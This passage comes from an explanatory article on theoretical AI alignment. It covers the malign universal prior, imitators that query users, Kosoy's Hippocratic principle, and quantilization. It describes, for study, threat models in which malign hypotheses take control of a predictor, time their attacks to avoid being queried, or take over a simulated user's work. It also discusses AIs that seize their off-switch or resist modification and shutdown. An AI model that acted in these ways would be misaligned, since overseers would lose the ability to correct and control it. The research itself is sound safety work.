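
The true hypothesis can start with less weight than one that involves scheming inhabitants. Besides the laws of physics, it must include "bridge rules" that specify where in the universe the predictor's data come from, and in a large universe these can take many bits. The attackers' hypothesis can leave out much of this information because they would target the predictors whose decisions matter most. If their hypothesis is 20 bits shorter in total, it starts with about a million times the weight of the true one, and this ratio stays the same as long as both predict correctly.

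One objection is that this is not an attack, because if a predictor that reasons properly concludes that it is probably in a simulation, its users should presumably believe the same. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes this view and partly abandons it. Kosoy defended a similar view in the discussion under Michael Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). She argued that if malign simulations really gave the shortest account of the laws of physics, people would almost certainly be living in one and would have bigger problems than AI. Christiano replied that a program may predict well by working out which parts of reality matter and attending to those, but that this is no reason to think reality works that way. Kosoy then withdrew her argument and agreed that a malign hypothesis could save many bits on the bridge rules.

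Another objection, raised in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that it is unclear how the inhabitants could understand the predictor well enough to control it without the computing power to run it. A reply to that post points out that algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency, but grants that a malign hypothesis would need a more efficient algorithm than the predictor's own. Christiano's argument is still disputed. Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject it along with five others in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, and conclude that advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause extinction.

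Kosoy first suggested changing the prior. It would still favour short descriptions of the laws of physics, but it would draw the bridge rules at random from finite automata, which are simple machines, with a generous allowance for their size. Bridge rules that take many bits to describe but little work to compute would then penalise the true hypothesis no more than a malign one. Christiano doubted that anyone could get every detail of a prior right, and feared that attackers would exploit any remaining errors. Kosoy replied that many biases would not help attackers, because a bias would favour attackers whose own universe fits it, and they would tend to share the bias and aim at universes like their own.

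A more ambitious idea is to find out what such attackers would be like. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* uses the name metacosmology for the study of which simple laws produce intelligent life, what that life would want and what resources it would have. This could in principle help design an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses, although Kosoy expects this to be very difficult. Her later physicalist protocol instead approaches the problem by describing the world from no agent's viewpoint.

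### Acting only where the plausible hypotheses agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator keeps several hypotheses, or models, of the user. It acts only to the extent that they agree, and otherwise asks the user to act. It does not try to identify malign hypotheses. Each model gives a probability for every action after every possible history. The imitator updates its beliefs about the models by Bayes' rule, using only the steps at which the user acted.

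At each step it ranks the models by their current probability. It keeps a model if that probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of the model and all those ranked above it. For example, suppose α is 0.05 and four models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. The third model stays because 0.08 is about 8% of 0.98, the combined probability of the first three. The fourth drops out because it has only 2% of the combined probability of all four.

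The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any retained model gives that action. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, the imitator queries the user, who then chooses the action.

| | Action a | Action b | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Model 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

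If model 2 is the true one, the user takes action a in 80% of the queries. The total probability of a is then 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.84, and that of b is 0.16, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 for the user alone. This error is bounded as long as the true model is among those retained. The imitator's own probability for an action is then never higher than the user's, and querying adds θ times the user's probability. An action is therefore at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the user, or 1.3 times in this example, and an action the user would never take has probability zero.

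Suppose that a malign model has predicted correctly for years and then predicts, with certainty, that the user will press a disastrous button. The true model predicts, also with certainty, that the user will leave it alone. For each action, the lowest probability assigned by any retained model is zero, so the imitator queries the user. The user leaves the button alone, and the malign model's probability falls to zero. This works even if the malign model had a much higher probability than the true one, provided the true one was still in the retained set.

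### The bounds on errors and queries

Let w be the prior probability of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that this model stays in the retained set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, because the inverse of the true model's probability does not rise in expectation as data come in. This inverse starts at 1/w, so the chance that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α/w. With w = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the true model stays in the set with probability at least 90%.

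The second theorem limits the queries. If |A| is the number of actions, the cubes of the query probabilities at all steps have an expected sum of at most

S = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

The imitator may never stop asking, but it asks less and less often. Over t steps, the bound implies that the expected number of queries is at most S^(1/3) × t^(2/3), which is a shrinking fraction of t. However, S is very large. With two actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.01, S is about 500 million, so the bound is vacuous for about the first 500 million steps. After a trillion steps, it limits expected queries to about 8% of steps. Since α has to be smaller than w, S grows roughly like w⁻⁴, so halving the prior probability of the truth multiplies S by about sixteen.

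The third theorem concerns events that are unlikely under the user. Like the theorems about delegation, it assumes that an action has the same effect whoever takes it. Let B be an event that would occur within t steps with probability p if the user acted throughout, and let x = (t²S/27p)^(1/3). With the imitator in charge, the probability that B occurs and the true model is never dropped is at most

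t²S / (27 × [ln(x / ln(1 + x))]³).

As p goes to zero, x grows without limit and the bound goes to zero, but very slowly, like a power of 1/ln(1/p). Over a trillion steps with the figures above, the bound drops below 1 only if p is smaller than about e^(−80 billion), so the theorem is informative mainly about things the user would practically never do. The imitator might also drop the true model, which adds a risk of up to α/w. Reducing this risk from one in ten to one in a million means dividing α by 100,000, which multiplies S by 10¹⁵.

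Unlike earlier theorems on imitation, this one does not assume a limit on how bad an outcome can be. Cohen and colleagues think this matters because people already keep truly devastating events below a 1% chance, and the rarer an event is when humans are in control, the worse it may be. They would worry much less if an event's probability rose from 1% to 2% than if it rose from one in a billion to 1%.

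In practice the imitator can do far better than its bounds. The paper simulates an employee of a travel agency who chooses restaurants for three demanding clients. Each choice has four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 3¹², or about half a million, possible models of the employee. A client who notices that the choices follow the wrong probabilities leaves. In twenty runs of 32,768 steps each, with a request on about three in eight steps, the imitator queried the employee an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. However, the imitator had a finite list of models, one of which was exactly right and none of which were malign.

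### How many queries malign hypotheses can force

In the forum discussion, Christiano described a case in which any safe imitator has to ask a great many questions. Suppose there are N hypotheses about the user, only one of them true, and N decisions to make. On one decision, all the wrong hypotheses predict the same disastrous action. On each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis disagrees with the rest. Every decision therefore sets N − 1 hypotheses against one, and the AI cannot tell when the one that disagrees is right, so it has to ask the user every time. If each hypothesis has a prior probability of 1/N, the number of questions is the inverse of the true hypothesis's prior probability. Christiano thought that for a realistic model of a human, this probability was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴).

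Cohen agreed, and added that the bound he had proved was even worse. But he thought the case did not realistically describe the whole learning process. If the first observation were a paragraph of ordinary text, for example, most wrong models would immediately fail to predict it, so the true model would gain probability quickly. The difficult phase would begin only when the remaining models could all predict correctly, and its length would depend on the ratio of the malign models' total probability to the true model's.

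Cohen and Christiano disagreed about the size of this ratio. Cohen's best guess was that the true model would be shorter than a malign one, which has to compute the truth and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, because it can compute a longer program and then run it. A malign model might do this with a compressed description of the user. If models run to a trillion bits, it would not be surprising for the true one to need 100 bits more than a malign one. The ratio would then be around 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, which would require far too many queries.

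Cohen also expected malign models to depart from the truth at similar times, because some moments offer much more influence than others. One query could then eliminate many of them. The models could wear out the user's patience by spreading their attempts over time, but no single model would gain from doing this for the others. Christiano answered that a competent attacker would avoid any moment at which the AI was likely to ask. On this view, if there are a billion malign models and the user will answer only a billion queries, the user should expect to lose at least as much as the billionth-best opportunity is worth to an attacker.

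Kosoy proposed a rule that accounts for the ratio directly, and calls the general method confidence thresholds. Suppose the user's behaviour is deterministic and the only possible actions are 0 and 1. Suppose also that the true hypothesis has a prior probability of at least δ and that all malign hypotheses together have at most ε. The AI first discards every hypothesis with a probability below δ. At each step, it adds up the prior probabilities of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and does the same for those that predict 1. It acts if one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or if the other is zero. Otherwise, it queries the user.

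When one total leads by more than ε, removing every malign hypothesis would not change which total is larger. When the totals are closer than this, the user's answer eliminates roughly half of the remaining probability, so after about log(1/ε) such answers only about ε of the probability is left. Each further query removes at least one hypothesis, and at most about ε/δ remain. The number of queries is therefore on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, this is about 10 + 1,000 queries, compared with up to a million without the assumption about ε.

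Christiano accepted that this settled the question for deterministic users and ideal Bayesian predictors. He expected the number to rise to about (ε/δ)² for users who act partly at random, since malign hypotheses could then shift the probabilities a little at a time. Kosoy thought extending the result to such users was mostly a technical matter, but Cohen was less sure, because small probabilities of error can add up over time without limit.

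The rule also assumes that following harmless hypotheses is safe, which Kosoy at one point called cheating. A sequence of actions may be dangerous even if each action comes from a harmless hypothesis. She suggested assuming instead that any dangerous strategy has high Kolmogorov complexity given a description of the user, so that harmless models would be unlikely to combine into a dangerous strategy by accident. Waiting for the user may also be unsafe, since Christiano said every aligned system might stop to ask at the same moment, perhaps in the middle of a crisis.

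### Realizability and computing cost

All these guarantees require the true model of the user to be among the hypotheses. Cohen argued that this requirement is easier to meet for an imitator than for an agent that has to model the world, because the imitator can be larger than the person it models. Even so, Cohen and colleagues call the assumption infeasible in many real contexts. They think the guarantee would plausibly still hold if the best available approximation of the user also gave disasters a low probability, but they do not prove this. Kosoy hoped that infra-Bayesianism could relax the assumption.

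Running many models at once also takes a lot of compute. Christiano expected efficient AI systems to run a single hypothesis most of the time. If they had to consult enough hypotheses to include the true one, the compute required could rise by a factor of about ε/δ. Kosoy replied that a malign hypothesis is an efficient program that somehow accounts for both itself and the universe it attacks, so an equally efficient predictor should be able to detect the same ambiguity. Christiano asked whether anyone knew how to write such a predictor, and Kosoy said she had several ideas but nothing near a solution.

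Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued that the problem was deeper for neural networks. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts one network step by step and ends with whichever well-performing model is easiest to find, without providing a ranked list of alternatives. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger replied that networks trained the same way tend to make the same mistakes. If none of them closely resembles the user, their agreement is weak evidence that an action is safe. In the same discussion, Cohen accepted a similar criticism from another reader and said he claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

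Kosoy then proposed training a network on artificial worlds drawn at random from a simplicity prior, where false predictions could do no damage. The network would be rewarded for accurate predictions and get nothing for abstaining. If the real world were like another draw from the same prior, a malign network could not distinguish training from use, and good behaviour in n test worlds would reduce the risk of failure in use to around 1/n. Hubinger thought a network capable of useful work in the real world would always find some way to distinguish them, for example by checking whether anyone had yet factored a certain large number. Kosoy answered that Hubinger's objection was to realizability, which Cohen's theorem also assumes, and not to neural networks as such. They agreed that the difficulty was realizability, but Hubinger seriously doubted that the assumption was useful in practice.

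### Making an imitator more capable than the user

Even a perfect imitator is only about as capable as the person it imitates. Adam Shimi, another participant in the discussion, objected that developers would abandon imitation as soon as some other method produced superhuman AI. Cohen agreed that imitation covers only prediction, and that an intelligent agent also needs to plan.

Kosoy suggests that this limit might produce an "imitation plateau". Imitation may be easier than learning to act well in general, because with enough computing power a human mind could be realizable for the learner while the world is still far too complicated to be. AI could then come close to human level before anyone knew how to build general intelligence directly. Such a system could still exceed the person it imitates, for instance by running faster or by simulating that person on a good day. The plateau might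 be short if computing power were plentiful.

Kosoy describes several ways to get more out of an imitator by changing what it predicts. The most powerful and most dangerous is to predict what the user would write after working on a problem for a long time, such as ten years. During those years somebody might build a malign AI, which could take over and write the answer itself. An accurate imitator would reproduce that answer in the present. Agreement among hypotheses doesn't prevent this, because the predictions are correct. Kosoy considered giving the simulated user a button to report such an attack, but a sudden takeover would leave no time to press it.

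The imitator can instead simulate the same short period repeatedly. In each round, the user has notes from the previous round but no memory of it. A thousand rounds of one week provide about nineteen years of thought without predicting the distant future. The method is weaker because notes convey intuitions badly and each user must spend time reading them. It also repeats the risk that a malign AI appears during that week. If the risk of a successful attack is 0.1% per round and the rounds are independent, the chance that no attack succeeds in a thousand rounds is only about 37%.

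However, the rounds need not be independent. If the imitator knew whether an attack that week would succeed, the outcome would be the same in every round, and the overall risk would again be 0.1%. Kosoy concludes that giving the imitator more information about the outside world makes this method safer. Rapid progress in AI makes it more dangerous, because the defences date from the start of the week, while an attacker can use whatever exists by the end. She would therefore let the simulated user move the starting date forward to use better defences.

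A third method has the user mark each piece of work as a success or a failure, and shifts the imitator's predictions towards successes. This is about as safe as repeating the week with notes, but weaker, since nothing carries over between attempts. It may need less data, because the imitator only has to predict what follows from one starting situation.

Many simulated copies of the user can also share the work in parallel, as in an organization where each person delegates parts of a task to subordinates. This only helps with tasks that people can divide. Kosoy at first considered it the safest method, since no copy works for longer than real time. She later noticed that the imitator would simulate the outside world separately for each copy, and each simulation would be another chance for a malign AI to appear. Linking the simulated worlds would remove the problem, but she did not know how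 to link them. She suggested that a complete design might simulate an organization whose members choose among all these methods, dividing the work where they can and using longer simulated time only for the rest.

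## Doing no worse than the user alone: the Hippocratic principle

An imitator does as well as the user by copying the user. In March 2021 Kosoy proposed the Hippocratic principle, under which an AI must do at least as well, in expectation under the user's beliefs, as the user would alone. An AI can meet this condition without copying the user, so it may act quite differently and may do better.

Kosoy argues that anyone who has such an AI should be willing to run it. By the user's own beliefs, running it is at least as good as continuing to think about other designs, because the principle already counts that thinking as part of what the user would do without the AI.

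### Regret that counts only harm

Kosoy states the principle for an extension of the setting in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the AI does not see the reward. Each of the AI's hypotheses, or universes, specifies an environment, a policy for the user and how good the user would consider each state to be. For a universe υ, let V_user(υ) be the expected value, by the user's judgement, of the state reached if the user acts alone, and let V_AI(υ) be the same quantity with the AI in charge. The principle requires

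E[max(0, V_user(υ) − V_AI(υ))] ≤ ε,

where E averages over the AI's prior on universes and ε is a small number.

The difference inside the brackets is the AI's regret relative to the user acting alone. Taking the maximum of this difference and zero makes the regret one-sided, so a gain in one universe cannot offset a loss in another. Suppose two universes are equally likely, and the best achievable value is 1 in both.

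| | Value in universe 1 | Value in universe 2 | Average regret against the optimal policy | Average shortfall against the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that always delegates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AI that takes a gamble | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The gambling AI has the lower regret against the optimal policy, but it violates the Hippocratic principle for any ε below 0.05. The principle allows gambles within a single universe. If a fair coin within one universe determined whether the outcome was worth 0.9 or 0.4, the expected value would be 0.65, above the user's 0.5, so the shortfall would be zero.

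The principle also permits many failures. An AI satisfies it even if it overlooks a cure the user would never have found, or continues towards a disaster the user would also have failed to prevent. A bound on regret against the optimal policy would rule out such failures, but traps can make that bound impossible to achieve.

The condition must hold no matter when one compares the two outcomes. Kosoy used a similar device in an earlier criterion, the dangerousness bound. This bound compares the AI with a safe baseline policy up to some event, after which both switch to the policy that is best according to the user's beliefs. Without this switch, an AI could pass by doing no immediate harm while destroying opportunities that a better AI could have used later.

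Kosoy suggested that a separate safety condition would also let developers use powerful components that nobody understands theoretically, as long as each proposed action came with a formal certificate of its safety. People would have to trust the program that checks the certificates, but not the component that proposes the actions. They would still need some protection against a component that does harm by other means, such as breaking into the computer it runs on.

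### Timeline-driven learning

To show that an AI can satisfy the principle and still be useful, Kosoy outlined an algorithm called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning. The user has a task that will either succeed or fail, such as building a defence against malign AI. The user and the AI share one output channel, for instance a keyboard, and at each step the AI either uses it or hands it to the user. The procedure is as follows:

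1. The user regularly reports a timeline, which gives the probability of having succeeded or failed after an hour, a day, a month and so on, if the user carries on without the AI.
2. By watching the user work, the AI learns what the user tends to do in each situation and how the reports change after different actions.
3. The AI draws several courses of action for the next hour from its model of the user, and picks the one it expects to lead to the best report at the end of the hour. This is a form of quantilization, with the user's own policy as the base distribution.
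4. The AI carries out this choice only if it can establish that doing so raises the user's chance of success. Otherwise it delegates.
5. At the end of the hour the user makes a new report, and the process starts again.

If somebody has manipulated the user or hacked the input channel, the report is corrupt, and Kosoy counts this as failing the task. So if the user's forecast is sound and the user acts alone, the forecast probability of failure within the next hour is an upper limit on the probability of corruption in that hour.

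Quantilization is only one way to meet the condition. Kosoy defines the AI as maximising the user's expected utility, subject to the Hippocratic principle, and uses quantilization to show that such an AI can improve on constant delegation. She describes the result as a feasibility proof. The guarantees would be better if the AI had more information, or under stronger assumptions about the user, such as that the user is roughly rational.

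### An example with numbers

Steven Byrnes's 2021 review, *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, illustrates the method with a user who estimates their chance of failing within the hour at 1% or less, and an AI that draws five samples. With some more figures, one can calculate how much such an AI would help.

Suppose the user is designing a defence system and will spend the next hour in one of three ways. With probability 20% they test the design, after which they will estimate their chance of eventual success at 15%. With probability 79% they keep writing, after which they will estimate it at 10%. With probability 1% they eat a cannabis brownie, become certain of success and ruin the project. The true chance of success for the user alone is 0.20 × 15% + 0.79 × 10% = 10.9%.

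An AI that simply sought the highest report would serve the brownie every time. An AI that draws five samples picks the brownie only if it is among them, which has a probability of 4.9%. If the samples include a test but no brownie, which happens 64.3% of the time, the AI picks the test. In the remaining 30.8% of cases, it keeps writing. Its chance of success is then 0.643 × 15% + 0.308 × 10%, or about 12.7%.

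| Samples drawn | Chance of the brownie | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the user alone) | 1% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 12.7% |
| 9 | 8.6% | 13.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 9.1% |

The AI has only done what the user might have done, but it has made both a useful action and a harmful one more common. It has to choose the number of samples so that the benefit outweighs the harm. With fifty samples, it would break the Hippocratic principle.

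The period must be short because people mostly want help with tasks they would probably fail at alone. Over the whole project, this user expects to fail about 89% of the time. Under the forecast, corruption could be almost as likely, and as many as nine in ten apparent successes could be false. Over one hour, the user expects to fail only 1% of the time, so a better report then is probably genuine. If the user still does not expect to fail soon, the AI can repeat the procedure. Kosoy describes this as gradually bending the user's trajectory towards success.

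If the next four hours offered the same proportional gain, the chance of success would rise to about 24%. The chance that the user had eaten the brownie at some point would be 22%, compared with 5% for the user alone. The principle permits this because the task is binary, so a corrupted outcome counts as no worse than an ordinary failure. If corruption might cause a catastrophe while ordinary failure meant only a missed deadline, the utility function would have to reflect the difference, or the AI would accept far too much risk.

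### What the design asks of the user

Kosoy's delegation theorems require a user who either never enters a trap or takes the best action more often than any other. Timeline-driven learning requires neither. The user may take dangerous actions as long as they can roughly predict how often. Byrnes gives the example of a user who plays Russian roulette and survives. An AI that assumed the user's actions were always safe might then sign them up for more rounds. A timeline-driven AI would use the user's forecast to recognize that their next hour carries some risk, and would limit how much risk it adds.

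In exchange, the user must be able to make good forecasts, and the AI must be able to learn both the user's policy and the reports they would normally make. A commenter on the review said that the scheme still required people to have convenient properties, such as well-calibrated estimates of success. Kosoy agreed, and described the design as one more step in relaxing assumptions that demanded less of the user than either form of delegative learning.

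Calibration is still a serious requirement. Suppose the user in the example reports a 1% risk of eating the brownie but actually eats it 5% of the time, and still writes 75% of the time. Alone, they succeed 10.5% of the time. With an AI that draws five samples, they succeed 10.4% of the time, and with nine samples, the optimal number according to the reported figures, they succeed only 9.1% of the time. The AI appears to satisfy the principle because it helps according to the user's beliefs, but it actually makes things worse.

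Errors in the user's forecast of eventual success matter less if they are uniform. If the user always doubled the probability of success, the AI would rank the options the same way. But if the user became too hopeful only when working on elegant mathematics, the AI would steer them towards elegant mathematics.

### Does the error grow with repetition?

Drawing five samples makes any course of action at most five times as likely as it would be under the user. If this is repeated every hour for ten hours, a particular sequence of actions could become 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, times as likely. One reader of Kosoy's proposal feared that a clever AI would exploit this. An AI with the goal of turning off the stars could choose, every hour, whichever ordinary-looking action brought that goal a little closer, and reach an outcome the user would almost never have produced.

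Kosoy replied that the reader had misunderstood how the repetition works. Each hour the AI selects only for the user's evaluation at the end of that hour, rather than setting a long-term goal and approaching it in small steps. Moving towards a distant goal therefore gains it nothing unless the user's forecast improves. In effect the user supplies the estimate of long-term value, and the AI only searches for ways to raise it over a short period. The risk of corruption in each hour does accumulate, but the user's new forecasts help to keep it in check.

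The reader accepted the correction but observed that it relies heavily on the user's estimates. This seems right, because an unnoticed error in the user's judgement in the first hour would carry over into the later reports, and nothing in the procedure would remove it.

### Better reports without better facts

The brownie is an easy case because the user knows in advance that eating it would be a failure. Kosoy's safeguard works less well against changes the user would not have considered corruption. For example, a persuasive but mistaken argument might raise the user's confidence without making them feel manipulated. If the user's forecast of failure did not include such arguments, it does not limit how likely the AI is to choose one.

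The same reader gave a related example from chess. Computers beat people partly by making moves that most people consider bad. An AI restricted to moves that look good to the user would lose some of this strength, and might still pick many moves that the user misjudges. Those moves might turn out well for reasons the user does not see, but the user would be approving them without understanding them.

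Kosoy replied that she prefers to model the user as good at both finding and judging plans, but lacking some of the AI's information, rather than as a poor judge. Someone who knows that a move came from an exhaustive search of the game can be confident in it without having the skill to see why it works. In chess, she said, the AI would use each cycle to find a way to reach a position that the user rates highly but could reach alone only by luck. Over a whole game, the AI would play much better than the user, though worse than an unconstrained program. Kosoy conceded that such an AI might not be competitive with an unaligned one, but thought it might be good enough. The reader accepted the model as an improvement, but would still not want an AI to use it when inferring their values.

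### Whether the AI can predict well enough

All of this assumes that the AI's predictions are accurate. Byrnes points out that the design depends on predicting what the user would do next and how the user would later rate the result. The AI can check both predictions in hindsight. If they are accurate and nothing leaks out through unintended channels, he considers the system safe, or at least no more dangerous than the user working alone.

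Byrnes doubts whether a safe learning algorithm could make such predictions. To judge whether a sentence the user is about to write will be fruitful, the AI must already have had the idea behind it and worked out the consequences. Byrnes argues that this takes a system that pursues subgoals and plans its own thinking, and that such a system might learn to seize control of its off-switch to keep thinking. The problem of its goals would then have to be solved before anyone could prove a regret bound for it. Kosoy agreed that an AI needs to learn how to direct its own thinking, and said she was trying to formalise this. In her framework, the danger appears as malign hypotheses in the prior, so a proof would have to deal with it.

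Even a well-behaved predictor may be a poor base for cautious optimisation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that are penalised for departing from a trusted policy, and found the penalty unreliable when the agent has only a Bayesian prediction of that policy. The result does not directly cover sampling from the best few options, but a similar concern applies because a predictor that is uncertain about the user gives some probability to things the user would never do. If the model gives the brownie a probability of 1% when the true figure is one in a million, the brownie has about a 5% chance of appearing among five samples.

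### Aligned or merely safe

Some participants in the discussion of Byrnes's review questioned whether an AI of this kind should count as aligned. One proposed two grades of alignment. An AI with the lower grade helps people work faster and better without doing anything more dangerous than they would have done alone, while an AI with the higher grade tries to fulfil their considered preferences. Another participant objected that alignment should be about values, so only the higher grade should be called alignment.

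One commenter defended the broader use by imagining an exact copy of a person's mind. Most people would say that the copy is aligned with the original, and an AI that samples from the person's own likely actions seems to be in a similar position. But the comparison weakens as the AI selects more strongly among those actions, because it becomes less like a slightly lucky version of the user and more like a powerful optimiser that picks user-like actions for its own purposes. The commenters largely agreed that the dispute was about words. They also saw value in the lower grade, since researchers could use such an AI to help build a better one.

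The Hippocratic principle alone guarantees safety, but it does not guarantee that the AI meets Kosoy's later Criterion A, which requires it to come close to maximising the user's expected utility according to the user's beliefs. The timeline-driven agent, as fully defined, also maximises that utility within the Hippocratic constraint. If the AI learns little about what the user wants, it can still delegate.

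### The Hippocratic principle and corrigibility

An AI is corrigible if it does not resist when its designers try to modify it or shut it down. The usual reason for wanting this is that the first version of an AI may contain mistakes that make it unaligned. Kosoy sees a paradox in this reasoning, because other mistakes might make the AI incorrigible too. Designers therefore have to assume that some parts of the system are free of mistakes, and corrigibility is well defined only once they have said which parts.

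The Hippocratic principle assumes that the AI has reliable information about the user's policy and preferences. This information may be incomplete, which gives the user a reason to modify the AI later. Because gains in one universe cannot offset losses in another, the AI may resist the modification only if it is highly confident that resisting would do no harm. Kosoy argues that the AI cannot reach that conclusion if its information is reliable and the modification is an improvement. To block an upgrade, a timeline-driven agent would also need a plan that stays close to the user's ordinary behaviour and ends with the user reporting a better outlook, and such a plan is unlikely to exist.

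Kosoy had made a similar case for the dangerousness bound, using an AI whose user tries to shut it down. The AI would permanently destroy value if it did something irreversible to make the user stop trying, and even harmlessly blocking the shutdown for a long time would lose value throughout the delay. An AI that met the bound could therefore resist only briefly and harmlessly before complying, assuming the user's stated beliefs endorsed the shutdown.

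Byrnes was suspicious of indirect arguments like these because corrigibility seemed very hard to achieve in every concrete algorithm he had considered. He wondered whether the difficult part had been hidden somewhere. Kosoy compared her approach with cryptography, where a proof covers every possible attack within the model without listing them. For the Hippocratic principle, the model's assumptions include reliable information about the user, and a miscalibrated user or a malign hypothesis would violate that assumption.

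Kosoy does not regard corrigibility as a goal in itself. An AI could in theory resist modification and always be right to do so, although in practice she would treat resistance as a very strong warning sign. A corrigible AI could also cause a catastrophe before anyone noticed that it needed correcting. Corrigibility is useful because it provides a margin of error, so approximate alignment is enough, but somebody has to specify how large the margin is and what kinds of error it covers. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she calls corrigibility "not especially natural" and is relatively pessimistic about designs based on it, but still lists the Hippocratic principle as a weak version that might be feasible.

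## Improving on imitation within limits: quantilization and AQD

Timeline-driven learning improves on the user by choosing among things the user might have done anyway. The general method is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor introduced in a paper that MIRI announced in 2015. Taylor was concerned with agents that maximise a utility function which omits something people care about. For example, an agent trying to make money on the stock market may ignore the risk of causing a crash. A quantilizer accepts an action that is very good by the stated utility function, rather than the best, in exchange for a limit on the harm that the function leaves out.

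### The bound on harm

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted policy, such as the user's. It ranks the actions by utility and keeps the best ones, up to a total base probability of q. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. At q = 1, it imitates the trusted policy. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions that the trusted policy might take.

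Let p(a) be the base probability of action a. The kept actions have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. It therefore takes a with a probability of at most p(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm from a that the utility function omits, and suppose that c(a) is never negative. Then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of the base policy.

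If the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster and q = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in ten thousand. This holds even if nobody knows which actions are dangerous.

The bound fails if c can be negative, meaning that some actions have benefits the utility function omits. Suppose the base policy chooses with equal probability between an action that does one unit of hidden harm and another that prevents one unit. Its expected harm is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 may always choose the harmful action, so its expected harm would be one unit, which is more than any multiple of zero.

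Taylor also proved that quantilization maximizes expected utility among policies that make no action more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. For instance, picking the best of ten samples makes any action at most ten times as likely, and on average gives an action at about the 91st percentile of the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has the same limit but averages the 95th percentile.

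The limit on each action matters because, if the harm could be anything, it might all come from the action whose probability rose the most. According to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, this theorem is the important part of Taylor's work. It applies when people can easily specify a safe policy but know nothing about the harm except that it is never negative. For such problems, *When to use quantilization* concludes that quantilizing gives the best guarantee, while unrestricted optimisation gives none.

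### How much selection can achieve

The factor 1/q limits success in the same way it limits harm. If the user would solve a problem with probability one in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves it with probability at most one in ten million. For success to be nearly certain, q must be no larger than the user's own probability of success.

Suppose the user succeeds once in a thousand attempts and causes a disaster once in a million. With q = 0.001, the AI succeeds almost every time, and the risk of disaster is at most one in a thousand. If disasters were as common as successes, the bound would not rule out the AI causing one every time. The AI's safety therefore depends on how much more likely the user is to succeed than to do something terrible that scores equally well. This ratio tends to fall as tasks become harder, because success becomes rarer but disasters may not.

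One critic dismissed quantilizers on related grounds, arguing that they are practically equivalent to a perfect optimiser whose plan must fit into log₂(1/q) bits. At q = one in a million, this is about 20 bits. A plan that short can still be useful or dangerous because the base distribution supplies the rest. The best of a million plans by a competent engineer could be very good, while the same amount of selection among random keystrokes would achieve almost nothing.

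Some experimental evidence suggests that moderate selection helps. According to a description of one project's code on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, a quantilizing agent earned more true reward than both an imitator and an ordinary reinforcement learner in every environment tested. Each environment let an agent exploit a difference between the reward it observed and the true one. The environments included simple simulations such as Mountain Car, so the results provide little evidence about rare disasters.

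### Quantilizing every step

If an AI quantilizes each action separately, the bound weakens quickly, as it did for hourly selection in timeline-driven learning. With q = 0.1, six steps can make a given sequence of actions a million times as likely. Suppose a disaster requires six particular actions in a row, and the user would take each with probability 0.1, so the user causes the disaster one time in a million. If each of these actions ranks highest at its step, it makes up exactly the top tenth of the distribution, so the AI takes all six with certainty.

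An AI that instead ranks whole plans for the six steps and quantilizes once, again with q = 0.1, causes the disaster with a probability of at most one in 100,000. To get the same guarantee by quantilizing each step, it would have to use q = 0.68, which rules out only the worst third of the user's actions. For a thousand steps, q would have to be 0.998, and the AI would do little more than imitate the user. Selecting among whole plans allows far more improvement on imitation for the same limit on risk, but the AI then has to predict and evaluate long courses of action before it starts.

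Repeated quantilization does less damage when the harm from each step depends only on the action at that step. If the total harm is the sum of these harms, quantilizing every step multiplies its expected value by at most 1/q. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends this case to environments with changing states, where the unknown harm is a penalty in the reward. The resulting policy needs to consider only the current state, as an ordinary optimal policy does, and the post gives a polynomial-time algorithm. But the disaster above comes from a combination of steps that are harmless individually, so a penalty on individual steps would not capture it.

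### Autocalibrated quantilized debate

AQD stands for autocalibrated quantilized debate, a protocol Kosoy has proposed for getting advice from a superhuman AI. In a debate, AI systems argue for competing answers and a human judge picks the winner. Kosoy mainly worries that a superintelligent debater could find statements, which she calls "Lovecraftian", that stop the judge from reasoning at all, so that an opponent's reply would no longer help.

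The debaters therefore quantilize what they say. The utility they pursue is the judge's ruling, and the hidden harm is the damage a statement might do to the judge's mind. For the base distribution, Kosoy considers three options:

- a uniform distribution over statements;
- a prior that favours statements a short and fast randomised program could produce;
- an imitation of human debaters, which would need protection against malign hypotheses.

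Only the third makes AQD an extension of imitation. It also has the strongest argument for safety, since people have no known way to produce Lovecraftian statements. But Kosoy doubts that an AI could reliably predict anything as rich as human debate.

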